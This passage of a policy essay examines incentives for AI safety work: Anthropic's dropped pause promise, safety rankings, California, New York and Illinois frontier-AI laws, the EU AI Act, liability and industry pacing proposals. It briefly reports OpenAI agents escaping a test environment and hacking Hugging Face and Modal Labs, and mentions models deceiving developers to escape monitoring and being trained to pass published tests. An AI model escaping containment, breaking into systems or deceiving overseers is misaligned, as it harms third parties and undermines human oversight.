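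The fall from 75% to 51% depends on other assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a guess that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. When the starting risk is 25%, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases the plan removes about half of the cumulative hazard, which is a more stable result than either percentage. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts. If the danger continued at full strength, a constant plan with the same allowance would still leave the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

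The AI Futures Project disagrees with Gan about timing. It wants development to slow most near the end, when the danger is greatest and capable AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, safety research is equally productive throughout, which favours starting early. Shifting effort from early to late could help only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. The design of a minimum share therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI improves safety research.

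### Authority to stop a launch

Reserved computing power supports research, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that the research shows to be dangerous. To prevent that, someone needs the authority to delay a launch. OpenAI gave a committee of its board that authority in 2024, and the company's pause in August 2026 shows that it will sometimes accept a delay.

A safety chief's pay can discourage them from delaying a launch. If they hold shares worth $10 million and a delay would lower the share price by 1%, ordering it would cost them $100,000, and most of the people the delay protected would never know. A fixed salary and a fixed term would reduce that pressure. The safety chief would still need frank information from engineers, whose bonuses may depend on the launch.

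Someone else may also be able to reverse the decision. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and help choose its board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust is meant for good governance in general, not specifically for AI safety.

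When a model's risk is uncertain, the rule for deciding whether to release it can matter more than who applies the rule. Anthropic (2026) describes models that pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't prove that the risk is high, and slower laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have appeared. Such a model would be released if the safety chief had to prove danger to stop a launch, but delayed if the product team had to prove safety first. Anthropic chose to release its models with stricter safeguards.

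### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that divided models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed at the time to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This gave safety staff unusual influence, because product teams needed them to finish their work before a launch.

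Anthropic credits the policy with speeding up the development of filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company introduced these filters and other stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company alone might be unable to provide some safeguards for more powerful models. For example, it cited a RAND report that found stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if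 competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument about impossible safeguards is a weak reason to abandon a promised pause, since the promise was meant for cases in which safeguards were not ready. The argument about competitors is stronger, because if one careful company stops and the others carry on, less careful developers may build the same dangerous systems. The models of AI races give different answers about whether rivals would slow down too.

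Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. Their reaction matters because a promise works only if breaking it hurts the company. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to test for three more months, launching gained it 30 and waiting saved it 10. A promise to wait would hold only if the developer lost more than 20 in trust, staff or customers by breaking it. Anthropic's share price and recruitment appear to have suffered little from the policy change, and rivals will have noticed that.

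The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company must publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Missing a public goal is embarrassing but doesn't delay a launch, so safety staff have less bargaining power than the old promise gave them. Anthropic can also revise the rules itself, and had issued three further versions by the end of May, according to its own list.

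According to TIME, Anthropic's new policy still commits the company to delaying development if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This avoids the problem of falling behind, but Anthropic judges both conditions itself. Anthropic confirmed in its October share filing that it has delayed some releases so that safety measures could keep up, but outsiders can no longer rely on a rule to predict when it will do so.

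### Public rankings

If promises are hard to enforce, public comparison might discourage companies from neglecting safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In December 2024, Anthropic received the best grade, a C, and Meta received an F. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Meta a D, but no company scored above a D for its plans to control much more powerful systems.

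The experts rely heavily on published documents and on the companies' answers to a survey, so a developer can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already follows, or one it will ignore. Publishing a policy has some value because employees and journalists can then point out when the company breaks it. But the small changes in grades are weak evidence that companies have changed their conduct, partly because the institute has also revised its criteria.

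The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers asked companies to submit reports and many released new information. By December 2025 it had fallen to about 40. The researchers had changed the questions and the set of companies in between, so the drop in scores may overstate the decline in disclosure. Still, it seems that a ranking can increase disclosure quickly without keeping it high.

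Companies would find it harder to improve their ranking through paperwork if it were based on tests of the models themselves. If a company were far behind its competitors in the published results, its managers would have a reason to assign staff to the problem, and those staff could cite any improvement at a promotion review.

Such a table would also encourage developers to train their models to pass the published tests. Its publisher could check for this by giving later models both the published tests and new, secret ones. If bad behaviour fell only on the published tests, developers would have trained their models to pass those tests. If it fell about equally on both, the ranking might have helped change how the models behave.

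## Laws, liability and outside audits as incentives

A company can ignore a bad ranking or rewrite a promise, but a legal duty is harder to escape, and it can change careers as well as products. Somebody has to carry out the duty, so the company creates a job and a budget for it. The person in that job can tell a product manager that launching without the required assessment would be illegal, which is a stronger argument than calling it unwise. Other employers have the same duty, so the experience also helps that person find work elsewhere.

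### What privacy law did for privacy staff

The closest precedent is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer. The officer reports to top management, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

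In 2016 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) estimated that the GDPR would require 75,000 data protection officers worldwide. By 2019 it estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered one in Europe. That figure overstates the number of new jobs, because one officer can serve several organisations and many have other work. If the average officer served three organisations and spent half their time on privacy, 500,000 registrations would amount to about 83,000 full-time posts. Some of those posts already existed, since Germany required such officers before the GDPR.

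The evidence on budgets is weaker. Before the law took effect, the IAPP and the accounting firm EY estimated that 500 of the largest companies would spend $7.8 billion preparing for it, or nearly $16 million each. Surveys by Cisco, which sells security products, put average privacy spending at $1.2 million in 2019 and $2.7 million in 2022. These figures cover different companies, so they can't be used as a before-and-after comparison. Other events also raised demand for privacy staff, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal at Facebook in March 2018 and new privacy laws in California and Brazil.

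Hiring more privacy staff did not always improve privacy. Economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers, many of which collect visitors' data. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors, but the total had recovered by the end of 2018. The drop lasted only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that only about 12% of the consent pop-ups they examined on popular British websites met the law's minimum requirements.

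Detailed rules may also give specialists less influence than vague ones, because a company can give a checklist to almost anyone. Legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading American privacy officers for a study published in 2011. They found that broad standards and unpredictable enforcement had strengthened these officers' position, because executives needed an expert to judge what a regulator might object to. For similar reasons, Deng and colleagues want AI rules to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. They also think governments can use the prospect of regulation to get companies to build up responsible-AI staff early.

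### What three American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A capable model trained with less computing falls below the threshold, so the laws could cover fewer capable models if training becomes more efficient.

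These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

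Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, which gives safety staff an argument they lacked when such policies were voluntary. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after SB 53 had taken effect.

SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although deceiving the developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped a test environment, and they hacked another company, Modal Labs, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The law probably didn't require a report unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised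 the risk of catastrophe.

New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) also requires large developers to register with a new office and share its running costs. This gives the office a source of funding that does not depend on finding violations.

None of this does much for ethics staff, because a hiring model that rejects thousands of qualified women would not meet the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The laws also may not last, since a federal law could override all three. Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that expects that override may hire consultants instead of creating permanent posts.

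### Audits by outsiders

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the auditor's pay from depending on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. If a head of safety has a title but no authority, the auditor should report it. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

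The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the same conflict of interest that Anderson criticised in European security schemes. The state could reduce it by assigning auditors or limiting how many years an auditor can serve. The audit checks whether the developer did what its framework and the law require, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

A different audit law in New York City has had discouraging results. Since 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission and publish an annual bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Illinois's revenue and computing thresholds leave less room for that kind of judgement.

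The Illinois law should create jobs for safety specialists outside the developers. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay until 2028 gives the field time to build auditing expertise. If six developers each needed 20 auditors, they would need 120 in total, equal to about 11% of the estimated 1,100 safety specialists in 2025. Accountants and lawyers could do some of the work, but METR's unfilled posts suggest technical auditors will be scarce.

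### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both safety and ethics. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and threats to fundamental rights. The AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, examine models and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

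The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI used in employment, education, credit and policing, matter more to many ethics specialists. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they start in August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Some organizations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, also from December 2027. The delay allows time for companies to prepare and for technical standards to be published. It also means that European law is creating demand for safety work sooner than for much ethics work.

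Enforcement has started quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Companies need people who know the safety work in detail to answer such questions, which gives those people a reason to meet with senior managers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

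The EU AI Office is short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

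### Fines and revenue

| Law | Distinctive duty | Maximum fine | Incentive it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Protect safety staff who report dangers | $1 million per violation | Makes it riskier to silence staff or break a published policy |
| New York RAISE Act | Report incidents in 72 hours and help pay for the regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Makes it harder to delay bad news |
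| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Pays outsiders to check safety work |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Address large-scale risks and answer the AI Office's questions | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Makes neglect expensive even for the largest developers |

The state fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they target. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the smallest these rules cover. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, or about $1 million every 40 minutes. If a week's delay cost it 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose $2.5 million, more than California's maximum fine for a single violation. The maximum fine for OpenAI under the EU rule would be about $390 million.

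Earlier versions of the California and New York laws had larger fines. The maximum in California's bill fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A company could still face several fines at once, and a public lawsuit could drive away customers and recruits. If its shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do, shareholders may also sue over misleading statements about safety. But the state fine alone isn't large enough for a safety manager to justify a month's delay.

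### Making developers pay for harm

Unlike a fine, liability grows with the damage. The developer in the earlier example gained 30 by launching early and bore only 10 of the 100 in expected harm. It would wait if courts made it pay for a little over a fifth of the other 90, so liability can change behaviour even when many victims recover nothing.

But victims often can't prove their case. Someone who loses money to an AI-written fraud, for example, may never learn which model wrote the message. If the developer paid for only a tenth of the other 90, its expected loss would rise from 10 to 19, and it would still launch.

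Bankruptcy limits liability even when proof is easy. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 10,000, an expected harm of 100. A developer with assets of 2,000 cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is at most 20, and it has a financial incentive to launch if it expects to earn more than 20. Large companies have the same problem with larger disasters. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed a million people, and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, the damage would be $10 trillion, more than six times what Anthropic was worth when it listed.

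Legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. When a model causes a smaller accident that reveals a danger of catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of a related accident costing $10 million. To cover the whole expected loss from the catastrophe, the court would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages for the accident, 10,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional, so the full version of Weil's proposal faces a serious legal obstacle.

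Compulsory insurance would cover damages that a bankrupt company couldn't pay, up to the limit of the policy. It could also help safety staff show managers that their work saves money. If an insurer charged 100 for an untested model and 20 for a tested one, the testing team would save the company 80 that year, even if there were no accident to prevent. However, insurers need past claims to set such prices, and there are few for AI. One faulty model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

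Some lawmakers want to reduce AI developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they had published a safety protocol and report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company that caused harm through carelessness could therefore avoid paying victims if it had published these documents. SB 315, by contrast, leaves existing rights to sue in place.

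The EU has moved the other way for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. People cannot claim for discrimination or loss of privacy alone, so the directive rewards preventing physical harm more than preventing many of the harms ethics researchers study. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that might have covered some of those harms.

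The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to design them securely and repair flaws for at least five years in most cases, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The Act set September 2026 as the start date for reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of them, and December 2027 for most other duties. A maker that repairs a flaw in an open-source component must share the repair with the component's maintainer. These rules should move some paid work towards fixing flaws, which Project Glasswing has shown to be the bottleneck, but they do not require companies to pay volunteer maintainers.

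### Protection for people who speak up

A legal duty achieves little if nobody outside the company learns of a violation. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally inform directors every quarter. In court, an employee must show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

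The Illinois Senate's text has a similar channel and ban on retaliation, but lacks the rule on proof. New York's final law has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In Europe, people working with AI developers can report violations confidentially through the AI Office's online tool.

The special whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill. Engineers whose jobs don't involve critical incidents must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, as must fairness specialists who find illegal discrimination. SB 53 also doesn't cover statements to journalists or the public, so it would not clearly have ended the agreements that let OpenAI take back shares from former staff who criticised the company.

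Protection from dismissal is also a weak reward for risking a career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. The state AI laws offer nothing similar. Even 30% of California's maximum fine would be only $300,000, less than the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for alignment research in January 2026. Fines would have to be much larger for awards to outweigh the pay a blacklisted researcher might lose.

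### Slowing every competitor together

Fines and liability change how much each company gains by rushing, but companies still race to launch first. A rule that slows them all could change that. Suppose 25 of the 30 that the developer gained by launching early came from its rivals' customers. Such a rule would then cost each company only 5 and save it 10 in expected accident costs.

This is the reasoning behind the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026. It had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) described it on 2 August, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter does not call for an immediate slowdown. In September the lawmakers behind the three state laws went further, urging developers in a letter to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing (New York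 State Assembly, 2026). Such an agreement could break antitrust law if competitors made it on their own, which is one reason to involve the federal government.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed more specific legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If each generation took six months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. The effect would be smaller if engineers spent the wait preparing the next training run, and a waiting period alone would not oblige a company to move them to safety work.

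David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In September, Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accused Anthropic of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Evidence from the GDPR offers some support for the worry. Johnson and colleagues found that the market for website technology became 17% more concentrated just after the law took effect, partly because Google and Facebook gained share. Like the fall in suppliers, the overall increase in concentration had faded by the end of the year.

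One reply is that the rules would burden the leading companies most. The state laws put their main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and a waiting period that starts when a company has a much stronger model would apply to the leader first. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a rule that slows everyone equally also preserves the leader's position. Industry support doesn't prove capture either. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, but so did every member of the state House who voted on it. The companies may have backed it because it protects the public, or because it is cheap to comply with. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of capture by exempting small developers, keeping companies off the bodies that set the standards, and giving outsiders access to the evidence.

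Other critics think the plan requires too little of the companies. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making advanced AI safe could take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development first and negotiate from there. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Their disagreement depends on how long the safety research will take. American rules could provide most of the time needed if it takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, a company that obeys those rules will still face foreign competitors that don't.
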